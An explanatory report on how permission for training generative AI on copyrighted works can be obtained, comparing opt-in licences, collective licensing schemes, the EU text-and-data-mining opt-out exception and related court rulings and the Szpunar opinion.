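# Consent to AI training on copyrighted works: opt-in licences, opt-out exceptions, orphan works schemes and extended collective licensing

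## Why is it hard to ask permission for training data?

Copyright gives the author of a book, article, song, photograph or film control over who may copy it. Protection starts when the work is created, needs no registration in most countries, and usually lasts for the author's life plus 50 or 70 years. Generative AI models, which produce text, images or music on request, are trained on very large collections of such works. Authors, publishers and AI companies are fighting in courts and parliaments over whether this training requires permission.

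Permission is hard to get because the collections are so large. In an April 2026 court filing, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, said that it had trained on song lyrics along with billions of other copyrighted items, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, assert rights in 10.8 million works. The owners of so many works include media groups, small presses, hobby photographers, and grandchildren of novelists who may not know that they own anything.

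### What a developer copies

Copyright restricts particular acts, above all reproduction, but not reading a book or learning from it. Whether a developer needs permission therefore depends on whether it makes copies, and at what point.

A developer usually makes several copies of each work to train a model. A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, downloads and stores each page. Other programs then strip out menus and advertisements, discard duplicates and save a cleaned version. Next the developer splits the text into tokens, short pieces that the model handles as numbers, and saves the result. During training, the computers load batches of tokens into memory, the model predicts each next token, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) to reduce the error. One article may sit on the developer's machines in three or four versions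 before the first adjustment. A finished model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data, and whether this makes the model itself a copy is unsettled. *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act* (Quintais, 2025) lists the question among the open problems of EU law.

According to the European Copyright Society's *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025), an opinion by a group of legal scholars, EU lawmakers chose as early as 1991 to treat any technical fixation of a work as a reproduction, however brief. Some of the scholars who signed the opinion dispute that choice. Under the current rule, most automated analysis of protected text needs either the rightholder's permission or an exception in the law. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on AI training. According to Stockholm University's *When AI builds on others' works* (2026), Advocate General Maciej Szpunar recommended in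 a non-binding opinion in November 2026 that the court leave the training questions in its first generative AI case unanswered.

Often one organisation collects the data and another trains the model. LAION, a German non-profit, published a dataset of web addresses of pictures, and commercial developers have used it. When a photographer sued, a Hamburg court held in 2024 that LAION's own copying fell under an exception for scientific research. But a developer who wants to train on the pictures still has to download them, and the European Copyright Society argues that this second copying needs its own legal basis. A permission that covers only the collector therefore does little to help the developer who trains the model.

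### The right to refuse and the people who hold it

The holder of an exclusive right can refuse a use for any reason, and can therefore also set a price or attach conditions. A right to payment is weaker, because the holder collects money but cannot stop the use. It does not help a novelist who does not want her books in a training set at any price. The difference also matters to a novelist who would happily sell, since a fee she negotiates reflects her ability to walk away. When she cannot refuse, a court, a tribunal or a legislature usually sets the fee.

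The rightholder, meaning whoever currently owns the copyright, is often a publisher, a record company or an heir rather than the creator. News publishers and stock image companies have been signing deals with AI companies, often exclusive ones. The European Copyright Society reports that publishers, producers and collecting societies are also sending creators new contracts and competing for the right to license training. A developer can therefore have a valid licence from a publisher whose authors object to AI training. The Society points out that EU law entitles authors and performers to appropriate and proportionate pay even then, but it expects the sums from training on masses of works to be rather small and hard to determine.

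Rightholders who cannot deal with every user themselves often act through a collective management organisation (CMO), also called a collecting society. A songwriter, for example, cannot negotiate with each radio station and café, so she gives a CMO a mandate, meaning authority to license only stated uses of her songs. The CMO sells one licence for its whole repertoire and divides the fees among its members. A writer who authorised a CMO to license photocopying in schools has not authorised it to license AI training, so a CMO that wants to license training must usually go back to its members first. Most countries have several CMOs, one for each kind of work. Those that deal with text and images are called reproduction rights organisations and belong to a federation called IFRRO. According to Stockholm University, IFRRO's members represent millions of authors, visual artists and publishers.

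### Copying without permission

Legislatures can create exceptions to the exclusive right, within limits that treaties set. The main limit is the three-step test. Under the Berne Convention, the oldest of the international copyright treaties, a country may allow copying without the owner's consent only

1. in certain special cases,
2. where the copying does not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and
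3. where it does not unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the author.

An exception has to pass every step of the test. One that lets libraries make braille editions passes easily, but one that lets schools copy whole textbooks would fail the second step, because textbook publishers normally earn their money by selling to schools. The World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) extends the test beyond copying to the other exclusive rights, and replaces "author" in the Berne text with "right holder".

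The European Copyright Society reads EU law as applying the test only to what happens in AI training. Competition from the finished model's output therefore does not count, but sales of datasets for training might. On that reading, an exception that seemed harmless when nobody sold training licences becomes harder to defend as the market for them grows.

In the United States, courts instead decide whether a use is fair by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. A fair use needs no consent or payment, even if the owner objects. By late 2026, the courts had only partly settled whether AI training qualifies.

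Only one appeals court has ruled, and it ruled against the developer. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, using Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in court decisions. In *Memorandum Opinion*, Judge Bibas (2025) reversed part of his own earlier decision and rejected the fair use defence. The Third Circuit affirmed on 29 September 2026, and *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (Claims Journal, 2026) calls the ruling the first of its kind. Its reach is uncertain because Ross's tool found existing court opinions and did not generate text, and because the judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" (Law360, *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*).

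In June 2025, two California judges sided with generative AI developers, each on narrow grounds. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate websites. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the court gave final approval in July 2026. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on a record with no evidence of market harm, as PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) notes, so authors with better evidence could still win.

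The largest case, the combined lawsuits against OpenAI, is still pending. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan to decide fair use without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). Two of the briefs disagree about whether anyone could buy permission for training data at all. Matthew Sag, a law professor who supports the fair use defence, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that "content licensing at internet scale is impossible". The Copyright Alliance (2026), which speaks for rightholders, says that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist.

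### What it costs to ask

Some arithmetic shows how both can have a point. All the prices and proportions here are illustrative. Suppose a developer wants 10 million works, and that finding an owner, writing to them and recording the answer costs $25, the price of perhaps half an hour of office work. Then:

10 million works × $25 per contact = $250 million

Asking permission for ten million works, at half an hour each, takes five million hours, or a year's work for about 2,500 people. For a billion works, it would cost $25 billion. That money pays only for making the requests, and none of it goes to authors.

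Many owners never reply and some refuse, which raises the cost of each permission further. If one contact in five ends in a yes, each permission costs $125 and the developer ends up with two million works instead of ten million. Works with several owners are harder to clear. If a song has three owners and each agrees independently with a probability of 60%, the chance of clearing the song is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%.

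These sums assume one contact for each work, which is too pessimistic for part of the collection. If 100 publishers own half of the 10 million works and negotiating with each publisher costs $100,000, the developer clears five million works for $10 million, or $2 each. If the other half belongs to 2.5 million individuals, contacting them at $25 each costs $62.5 million, or $12.50 a work, before anyone has answered. The Copyright Alliance's claim fits the first half well. Sag's fits the second half, and it fits the open web even better because nearly every page there may have a different owner.

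Automation will reduce the $25 cost of each contact. AI agents can search registers and send letters, and at 25 cents a contact, asking about the 10 million works would cost only $2.5 million. But a letter to an author's defunct publisher will still get no answer. The Anthropic settlement gives some idea of how many owners would not respond even under the best conditions. It offered about $3,000 a book, had lawyers to publicise it, and covered only books with a US copyright registration, which are easier than most to trace. Authors or publishers claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books, the Associated Press reports. This is evidence against the idea that owners are generally unreachable, but nobody claimed the other 43,000 or so books. A training licence would probably pay far less per work, and a blog post has no registration to trace.

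### What silence can mean

Any system for training data needs a rule for copyright owners who do not answer requests for permission. Opt-in licences, opt-out exceptions, orphan works schemes and extended collective licensing each treat these owners differently.

Under an opt-in licence, a developer may use only the works of rightholders who have agreed, either directly or through a mandate to a CMO, and must leave out the works of those who do not reply.

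The EU's 2019 copyright directive has an opt-out exception for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital text and data to find patterns and other information. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for TDM without permission or payment, unless the rightholder has opted out by making what the law calls a reservation.

An orphan works scheme covers works whose owners nobody can identify or find. Someone who wants to use such a work must first make a diligent search for the owner. If the search fails, the law or a public authority permits certain uses. An owner who turns up later can usually stop the use or claim payment.

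Under extended collective licensing (ECL), which the Nordic countries developed, a licence can cover the works of rightholders who did not agree to it. A collective management organisation (CMO) that represents many rightholders in a field negotiates the licence, and the law extends it to works of the same kind by non-members, meaning rightholders who have given the CMO no mandate. Non-members can claim a share of the money and can normally withdraw their works, which is called exclusion.

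Unlike the other structures, a statutory licence permits the use in return for payment even if the owner objects. Under the others, whether silence amounts to real consent depends on conditions such as whether the owner ever heard of the scheme.

Three measures help in comparing these legal structures. The first, coverage, is the share of the works a developer wants that a structure makes lawful to use. If the developer wants 10 million works and can lawfully use 4 million, coverage is 40%. Coverage depends on which works the developer wants, so a licence that covers nearly every newspaper in Norway may cover almost none of a dataset drawn from the whole web.

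Representativeness is the degree to which a CMO's mandates cover the rightholders and works for which it licenses. It can differ greatly depending on whether one counts people or works. For example, a CMO with mandates from 5,000 of a country's 50,000 writers represents a tenth of them, but if those 5,000 wrote most of the books in print, it represents most of the books.

The last measure is how a scheme treats non-members, including whether they learn that someone is using their works, can withdraw them, and receive the same money as members. An opt-in licence raises the fewest concerns here because it doesn't allow anyone to use a non-member's work, and nobody owes the non-member anything. Its difficulty is coverage, which depends on how many rightholders a developer or collective management organisation (CMO) can persuade to agree.

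## Whom do opt-in licences reach?

A developer can get an opt-in licence in two ways. It can make a direct deal with a rightholder that owns a large catalogue, such as a newspaper group, a book publisher or a record company. Or it can buy a voluntary collective licence from a CMO. This licence covers the works of many rightholders who have each agreed to take part. Direct deals came first, and CMOs are still signing up their first customers for training licences.

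### Direct deals

The British Film Institute counted at least 79 direct deals worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026). Their terms vary widely. Ed Newton-Rex of the campaign group Fairly Trained describes two of them in *AI and copyright* (2025), a transcript of evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. HarperCollins has licensed books at $5,000 each, while Stability AI, his former employer, licensed 800,000 songs for a share of its revenue. At $5,000 a song, that catalogue would have cost $4 billion, which no start-up could pay in advance.

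Some deals include no copyright permission. Reema Selhi of DACS, a British CMO for visual artists, told the committee that AI companies pay image banks for access to good files and their descriptions, as Perplexity did with Getty Images. She said many artists get nothing from these deals because the companies do not think they need copyright permission. The number of deals is therefore a poor guide to coverage, and the deals also vary enormously in size.

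Small rightholders rarely get such offers, because negotiating with each of them costs a developer too much per work. Serena Dederding, general counsel of the UK's Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), told the Lords that direct deals tend to be between larger developers and larger publishers and news organisations. Small developers are also at a disadvantage, since only well-funded companies can afford many deals.

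### How a collective licence works

In Britain, authors and publishers first give mandates to the societies that own CLA, which then sells the licences. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) represents about 130,000 authors, and Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) represents more than 4,500 publishers. DACS and PICSEL represent visual artists.

The mandate also fixes the permitted uses. As Wiggin's *AI and Publishing* explains, publishers who join CLA's new AI scheme choose which works to offer and for which of three purposes:

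- training a model;
- fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of texts, such as medical journals;
- retrieval, in which an AI system looks up documents when a user asks a question and uses them in its answer.

A developer can delete a document from a retrieval system when the licence ends, but cannot easily remove what a model learned from the same document in training. A publisher might therefore agree to retrieval for a year and refuse training altogether.

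The CMO and the developer then agree on a fee, which may be a lump sum, a share of revenue or a payment for each use. Because the licence is voluntary, the CMO can turn down a poor offer.

The next step is reporting, which the Swedish music society STIM has worked out in most detail. STIM's *License for AI services* requires the developer to hire an approved company to analyse the music its service generates. The company estimates which recordings and compositions influenced each new song, and by how much. The developer then sends these estimates to STIM with the standard code for each composition. Nobody can observe this influence directly, so a songwriter's payment depends on how accurate the estimates are.

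Finally, the CMO distributes the money. CLA passes its revenue to its member societies, which pay authors, publishers and artists. Mondaq's *UK's collective licensing initiative aims to harmonize AI and copyright law* reports that ALCS and PLS will share out the AI fees under their existing rules. The amounts could be small. If a developer paid £10 million, authors received half, and all of ALCS's 130,000 authors took part, the average author would get about £38 before the societies deducted their costs.

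### Three licences in late 2026

CLA has been slower to introduce its generative AI licence than it planned. ALPSP's *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence* (2025) announced the project in April 2025, and CLA aimed to launch it in the third quarter that year. The first stage began only in March 2026, when PLS started inviting publishers to opt in. Tobitt's *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (2026) reports that the works will go into an online store that AI companies can use for a fee, and that CLA was in early discussions with those companies at the time.

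In September 2026, PLS's *IPG Autumn Conference 2026* (2026) still called collective licensing "a possible route" for publishers. CLA's *Generative AI Solution for Businesses* offers to indemnify developers against infringement claims by third parties. It has an enquiry form instead of a price and names no customers.

The CLA licence covers only text. Selhi told the Lords that DACS and PICSEL have not joined because they cannot tell where a developer got its pictures. The same painting may appear on a book cover, inside a magazine and in a visitor's photograph of a gallery wall, and different people may have the right to license each copy. DACS wants developers to disclose their sources first.

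In September 2025 STIM licensed Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make covers and AI-generated songs, and chose the company Sureel to do the attribution. STIM publicised the agreement as the world's first of its kind. STIM represents more than 100,000 songwriters, but the licence covers only creators who have explicitly agreed to take part, according to RouteNote's *Collecting society, STIM launches pioneering AI music licence for creators*. Music Business Worldwide quotes STIM describing "a deliberately limited repertoire".

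Under STIM's terms, a developer who retrains its model needs a new licence, and large advertising campaigns, television and film require separate agreements. STIM normally licenses only compositions, so a developer who trains on recordings must also get permission from the record companies. The first version of the licence, however, includes the recordings for a selected catalogue.

In the United States, the Copyright Clearance Center (CCC), a CMO best known for licensing companies to copy articles, sells AI permissions in two products. *Collective licensing for AI*, published by CCC's Australian counterpart, Copyright Agency, lists them as an annual licence with AI rights and an AI Systems Training License, but gives no sales figures for either. Copyright Agency's own AI licence covers only what employees put into prompts, and its planned extension to journal articles and other works depends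 on members authorising it.

A 2025 Council of the EU questionnaire of member governments, quoted by Wolters Kluwer, found that licensing by CMOs for AI training "remains rare in the EU". Wolters Kluwer attributes this to the design of voluntary licences, which cover only people who hear about them and choose to join. Small and independent creators often lack the time or knowledge to join. The resulting catalogue is incomplete, which makes it less attractive to developers. A law that extends the licence to non-members would fill the gap but would weaken consent somewhat.

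Lack of demand matters at least as much. DACS contacted nearly every company that makes image generators, and many replied that they would wait for the British government to decide on copyright and AI. No AI company wanted to pay for DACS's own bank of about 200,000 images, even though some are available nowhere else. Newton-Rex said investors have turned down companies for licensing their data, because competitors who pay nothing have lower costs.

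### How many writers would agree?

ALCS's survey report *A Brave New World?* is the best-known evidence that creators would join a collective scheme. It reports that 81% of respondents were in favour. ALCS emailed its members, promoted the survey on social media and received 13,574 responses between 27 June and 16 August 2024. Almost all came from writers, and the rest from people managing literary estates.

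ALCS asked whether respondents would "want to be part of this" if it could "secure compensation for the use of writers' works to train AI" where licensing author by author was not viable. Of the respondents, 11,008 (81%) said yes, 5% said no and 14% said it depended.

This question is about compensation and does not cover permission for training, but ALCS summarises the result as support for "a collective licensing solution". Later in the same survey, ALCS asked whether respondents would be happy to support a licence permitting the use of works to train AI systems, and 48% said yes, 17% said no and 35% were not sure. This later question is much closer to what a developer needs, so 48% is the better estimate of support.

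Even that may be too high for writers in general. People who answer a survey from their collecting society are more likely than others to care about licence fees, as Self-Publishing Advice points out. The 11,008 who said yes to compensation are about 8% of the authors ALCS represents, and nobody knows what the majority who did not respond would do. Selhi reported a similar result for artists. Of the 1,000 whom DACS surveyed, 84% would license their works if they were paid, although many were worried about AI.

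The two ALCS figures lead to quite different coverage. Suppose a CMO's members own 3 million of the 10 million works that a developer wants. If the owners of 81% of the members' works opt in, the licence covers about 2.4 million works, or 24% of the total. If the share is 48%, it covers about 1.4 million, or 14%. Actual coverage would probably be lower, since saying yes in a survey is easier than registering a catalogue.

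### Who says yes?

An opt-in licence requires the rightholder's consent, but not always the creator's. This qualifies the argument, often made by supporters, that opt-in licences offer the best form of consent because no work is used for training without permission.

In the British scheme, PLS asks publishers for consent. According to Wiggin, publishers control which works are included and for which uses. Wiggin mentions no separate veto for authors, although ALCS helped develop the scheme and CLA directs interested authors to ALCS. In the ALCS survey, 81% of writers wanted ALCS to manage any AI licensing for them, while 4% preferred to go through their publisher.

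Publishers can also license books directly to AI developers without the authors having opted in. Cambridge University Press asked its authors for permission before licensing their books for training, a step the University of Edinburgh praised. De Gruyter Brill's *Information for authors on artificial intelligence* promises to seek explicit consent from authors "where possible". UCL Press reports that other academic publishers have signed deals and let authors opt out only in some cases. For authors who can only opt out, the system is in effect an opt-out one, even though the developer has signed an opt-in licence.

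Authors have some say over AI licensing when they sign a contract. An academic who assigns the whole copyright to a journal usually gives up the decision as well. A novelist who licenses only print and ebook rights has a good argument that she kept the right to license AI training. In May 2026 the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, published model clauses that forbid AI uses without the author's consent and treat AI licences as a separate right with its own payment. The clauses help with new books, but millions of older contracts do not mention AI.

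CMOs have mostly avoided applying old mandates to AI uses. When CLA wanted to let office workers put licensed articles into AI tools, PLS consulted its publishers and asked them to opt in, according to PPA's *PLS consultation on workplace generative AI licensing proposal*. That permission did not cover training, so PLS had to ask them again for the new scheme. STIM also asked its songwriters for explicit consent. This protects members, but a CMO with 40 years of photocopying mandates has almost none for AI training when it begins to license it.

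Consent also means less if the owner believes developers will use the work anyway. Of the 1,046 ALCS respondents who thought developers had trained on their work, only 73 said they or their publisher had given permission. One of the others may accept a small fee because it seems better than nothing. Opt-in still provides stronger consent than the alternatives, as long as the work's creator signs the licence and a refusal keeps the work out of training.

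### Are licensing markets growing fast enough?

Rightholders reply that today's low coverage proves little because the market is young and growing quickly, and they have a good deal of evidence. The Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists licences and partnerships. At the publishers' conference in September, PLS's chief executive Tom West and two other speakers put known revenue from AI data licensing at $3.2 billion since 2023. Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026) reports that CNN and the British newspaper group Reach have joined Google's AI news partners.

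West also expects developers to need licences more as websites block their crawlers and lawsuits multiply. He told Tobitt that AI companies struggle to source niche content from many separate rightholders, and that collecting societies have 40 years of experience in clearing such permissions.

The growth is real, but $3.2 billion buys relatively few licences at the prices large rightholders charge. If developers had spent all of it on books at HarperCollins's price of $5,000, they would have licensed 640,000 books. At $50 each, 10 million works would cost only $500 million. The best argument for a collective licence is that a CMO could make such low prices practical by handling millions of small payments, though owners would still need to join.

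Much of the newer licensing also has little to do with training. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first customer of a collective licence for publishers' content. Deck (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* that payments depend on how much an AI product retrieves or displays and whether it credits the publisher. This favours publishers with up-to-date content. Attendees at the PLS conference heard that demand is strongest for news, scientific and medical journals, reference works and local-language material, so a publisher of old novels may wait a long time for an offer.

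The growth of licensing also depends on the law. Newton-Rex thinks that AI companies license mainly to avoid lawsuits, and that demand has been highest for music partly because record labels sue readily. If American courts decide that most training is fair use, developers will still pay for data they cannot otherwise get, but they will have little reason to pay for books and web pages they can lawfully copy. In the EU, the opt-out exception already lets them train on such works without paying.

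## How does an opt-out exception turn silence into permission?

An opt-out exception lets a developer use a work when its owner says nothing, whereas an opt-in licence requires the owner to agree first. Suppose a developer wants 10 million works. The owners of 1 million would agree if asked, the owners of another 1 million would object, and the rest would never answer. An opt-in licence would cover 1 million works, while an opt-out exception would cover 9 million, if everyone who objects does so in the way the law requires.

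The EU's opt-out exception is in *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019). Member states have to write directives into their own law, so courts apply national versions, such as section 44b of Germany's Copyright Act. Two articles of the directive allow text and data mining (TDM). Article 4 lets anyone, including a company, mine works unless the rightsholder has reserved their rights. Article 3 covers only research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, which may mine works even when rights are reserved.

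### What a developer may do under Article 4

The directive's definition of TDM mentions patterns, trends and correlations. Training fits it fairly well, because a model captures statistical patterns in text. Some scholars disagree. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* argues against applying the exception to generative AI, partly because a model's output can replace the works it learned from. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has weakened this objection by requiring developers to respect reservations made under Article 4, which would make little sense if Article 4 did not cover training.

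The developer must have lawful access to the work. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, give subscriptions, open access policies and content freely available online as examples. So a developer may copy a newspaper's free articles but cannot rely on Article 4 to download novels from a pirate library. Most of the books covered by Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement would not meet this condition.

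Article 4 permits "reproductions and extractions", where extraction means taking material out of a protected database. This covers the downloaded page, the cleaned version and the tokens, but not publishing the collection or letting a chatbot repeat an article to its users.

GEMA, the German music collecting society, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that the Article 4 exception did not cover this. The court reasoned that a model that can reproduce a song contains the work itself, not just information about it. By that reasoning, a developer can lawfully copy a song to train a model and still infringe copyright if the model memorises it.

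Developers may keep their copies for as long as text and data mining requires, and German law then requires them to delete the copies. Nobody has settled how long a company may keep them if it trains a new model every few months on much the same collection. It is also unclear what happens when an owner makes a reservation after the first model is finished. Each training run makes new copies, at least in the computers' memory, and each of those copies needs a legal basis. A reservation made before the next run should therefore apply to that run, but it cannot undo earlier training.

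Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The New Copyright Directive* explains that Recital 17 justifies the lack of compensation for research mining by the limited harm to rightholders. Limited harm is a reasonable assumption for a university studying old newspapers, but it is much less obvious for a company that sells a chatbot.

### What counts as a reservation

The exception applies only if the rightholders have not "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for online content. The word "expressly" means that an owner must state an objection. Leaving a page without a licence does not count, and a bare copyright notice probably doesn't either, since it doesn't mention mining.

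The directive lets the rightholder object, but the rightholder may not control the place where the work appears. A journalist who has kept the copyright in her articles cannot edit the newspaper's website. A novelist who has sold all her rights depends on the publisher to object, just as she depends on it to refuse an opt-in licence.

The appropriate way to opt out depends on how people can get the work. Under recital 18, a rightsholder can opt out a printed book or a private archive by contract or unilateral declaration, so a notice on a book's copyright page could be enough. For content on the open web, the opt-out must be machine-readable, and the recital's examples include metadata and a website's terms and conditions.

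The usual tool for opting out on the web is robots.txt, a text file that lists crawlers and the pages they should not visit. Website owners have used it since the 1990s, mainly to steer search engines. A publisher who wants to keep OpenAI off its whole site names OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, and adds a line that disallows every page. Because the file works crawler by crawler, an owner who wants to appear in search results but stay out of training needs each company to separate the two. Google does this with a label called Google-Extended. Blocking it keeps a site's pages out of Gemini's training without removing them from Google's search index.

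It is less clear whether website terms count as "machine-readable". Any computer can load a sentence such as "no automated copying", but a simple crawler cannot interpret it. If a simple program must be able to act on the objection, owners have to learn the technical formats. If ordinary sentences count, developers have to interpret the legal terms of millions of sites before they copy anything. Recital 18 mentions terms and conditions, which favours the owners, but it does not explain how a machine should read them.

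### Why research bodies can ignore a reservation

Article 3 contains no reservation clause. The directive also makes contract terms unenforceable if they prevent mining that Article 3 allows, so a publisher that sells a university a journal subscription cannot forbid the university from mining the journals. Article 4 has no such protection, so a publisher can forbid mining in its contract with a company.

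EU lawmakers wanted to spare researchers from seeking further permission for material they could already read, and they expected little harm to publishers. To limit that harm, they defined research organisations narrowly. Each must operate on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research or have a public interest mission that a member state recognises. No company with decisive influence over the organisation may get preferential access to the results. Museums, libraries open to the public, archives and film or audio heritage institutions also qualify. All these bodies must use the copies for scientific research and store them securely.

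Researchers still need lawful access to the works they mine, so an owner who cannot stop a university from mining an archive may still be able to refuse the university access. Szkalej argues in *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining* (2025) that this condition can force researchers to ask for access to data and may even make the exception unusable.

Under Article 3, an owner's objection does not bind a non-profit that builds a dataset for research. A company that later trains a commercial model on the same works must respect the objection. The company must check the original web pages again, because the research dataset may not record which rights the owners reserved.

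### What the AI Act adds

A reservation is useful only if developers look for it. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Under that policy, they must use state-of-the-art technology to identify and respect reservations. Providers must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content.

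Copyright law normally applies only to copying within a country's territory, so a developer that trains in Texas could argue that EU copyright law does not apply to it. But according to a recital of the AI Act, anyone who sells a model in the EU must have the copyright policy, wherever the training took place. The European Commission can fine providers, but an owner who wants compensation still has to sue for copyright infringement, and may then have to prove that some copying happened in the EU.

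The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that spells out the copyright policy. Companies that sign it promise to:

- avoid getting around paywalls and other technical protection when they crawl the web;
- leave out websites that courts or public authorities in Europe have identified as persistent large-scale infringers;
- follow robots.txt and other widely adopted machine-readable formats;
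- take steps to stop their models from producing infringing output;
- name a contact point for complaints from rightholders.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code, and Meta refused. Following the code is one way to show compliance with Article 53, so a company that does not sign has to show it by other means.

The training summary gives owners only limited help. Under the Commission's template, providers should list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. That list will probably include a national newspaper but not a poet's small website.

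### How courts have judged reservations

The Hamburg case against the non-profit LAION has produced the most detailed rulings so far. Robert Kneschke, a photographer, sold pictures through a stock image agency. In 2021 LAION downloaded a preview of one of them from the agency's website. Software checked that the picture matched its written description, and LAION then published the link and the description in a dataset of nearly 6 billion entries. The agency's terms, written in English, prohibited using automated programs to access or download its content.

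The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim on 27 September 2024. It held that comparing pictures with descriptions was TDM because it analysed correlations. It then relied on Germany's implementation of Article 3. LAION offered its dataset free of charge, and the court accepted that building a dataset can be scientific research if it prepares for later discoveries. Kneschke argued that commercial AI companies influenced LAION, but he did not show that any of them got preferential access to its results.

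Article 3 decided the case, so the court did not need to rule on the agency's terms, but it was inclined to accept ordinary language as machine-readable. The judges thought it would be odd if AI developers, who have built programs that understand written text, could ignore an objection because it was written in sentences. They also thought a photographer could rely on a reservation made by his agency.

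The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025, but disagreed with the lower court on this point. It held that the German versions of both Article 3 and Article 4 protected LAION. A reservation had to be in a form that software could process automatically at the time of the copying, and Kneschke had not shown that programs available in 2021 could process the agency's terms in this way. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

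Under the appeal court's test, the same written opt-out could be invalid in 2021 and valid in 2026, because checking a page of terms with a language model now costs very little. This helps owners today but hurts those whose works are in the older datasets, many of whom had only written terms at the time.

HowardsHome, a Dutch news monitoring service, collected articles from the websites of several publishers, including DPG Media, and sent its customers overviews with links. The publishers' robots.txt files were in the right format for an objection, but they blocked particular AI crawlers, such as GPTBot, and not HowardsHome's. When the publishers sued, the Amsterdam District Court held on 30 October 2024 that they had not reserved their rights against HowardsHome. They had not shown that they objected to mining in general, so the service could rely on the exception.

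The ruling follows the wording of the files, but it is demanding for publishers. They must either know the name of every crawler, including future ones, or block all crawlers and risk disappearing from search engines. A general signal against training would solve this. Patrick Cornelißen, who runs a German AI news site, writes in *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect such a signal in robots.txt.

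Hungarian courts have sent the EU's Court of Justice its first three cases on generative AI. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) lists *Manchester United Fanatics Klub* and *Mobilguru*, both pending, alongside *Like Company v Google*.

### The Szpunar opinion

The claimant in *Like Company* runs Hungarian web portals, one of which covers Lake Balaton. In July 2023 it published an article about a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. When a user asked Google's chatbot for a summary, the answer described a 25-metre pool that the article never mentioned, according to Rijo (2026), *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. Like Company sued Google over the chatbot's answers and over training on its articles. It relied on the right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over online uses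 of their publications, not on copyright in the articles.

The Budapest court asked whether training involves reproduction and, if so, whether Article 4 covers it. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised against answering. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) gives his reasons. He saw no evidence that Google trained on Like Company's articles, and he concluded that the publisher's right does not apply to training because training is not an "online use" of a press publication.

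In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he still discusses training, but warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. He concludes that training involves reproduction and that, as a rule, the TDM exception permits it, based on the exception's wording, context and purpose.

Szpunar also says what developers must do in return. According to Cornelißen, they may not collect works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or get around technical protection. They must also respect reservations, and Szpunar accepts ones made through robots.txt or Google-Extended. Website terms can also be enough if current crawlers reliably understand them. His view here is closer to the Hamburg appeal court's than to the lower court's, since he and the appeal court both consider what software can actually do.

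Szpunar then applies each step of the three-step test and finds that training is a special case, does not conflict with normal exploitation and does not unreasonably prejudice rightholders. The second step is the hardest for him because developers already buy training licences. Thibault Schrepel, a competition law scholar, has indexed the opinion's claims about the market in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026). Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. He also writes that individual licensing would involve considerable transaction costs and that copyright does not protect against competition as such.

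The transaction cost argument works well for the millions of owners whom no developer would ever pay to contact. They lose little from an exception because nobody would have bought a licence from them. The argument is weaker for a large publisher, which could have sold one. But a large publisher can reserve its rights and then sell a licence, so Article 4's compliance with the test depends largely on the reservation. If reservations turned out to be hard to make or easy to ignore, Article 4 would have much more difficulty passing the second step.

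Scholars disagree about how much the test limits training. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* argues that the test, applied rigorously, constrains training more than most participants in the debate admit. Martin Senftleben, a copyright professor, thinks the test should not become a "backdoor" for setting the TDM exceptions aside. IPKat's *TDM exceptions don't allow all unlicensed AI development* (2025) quotes him and replies that every exception must pass the test, so applying it to TDM adds nothing new.

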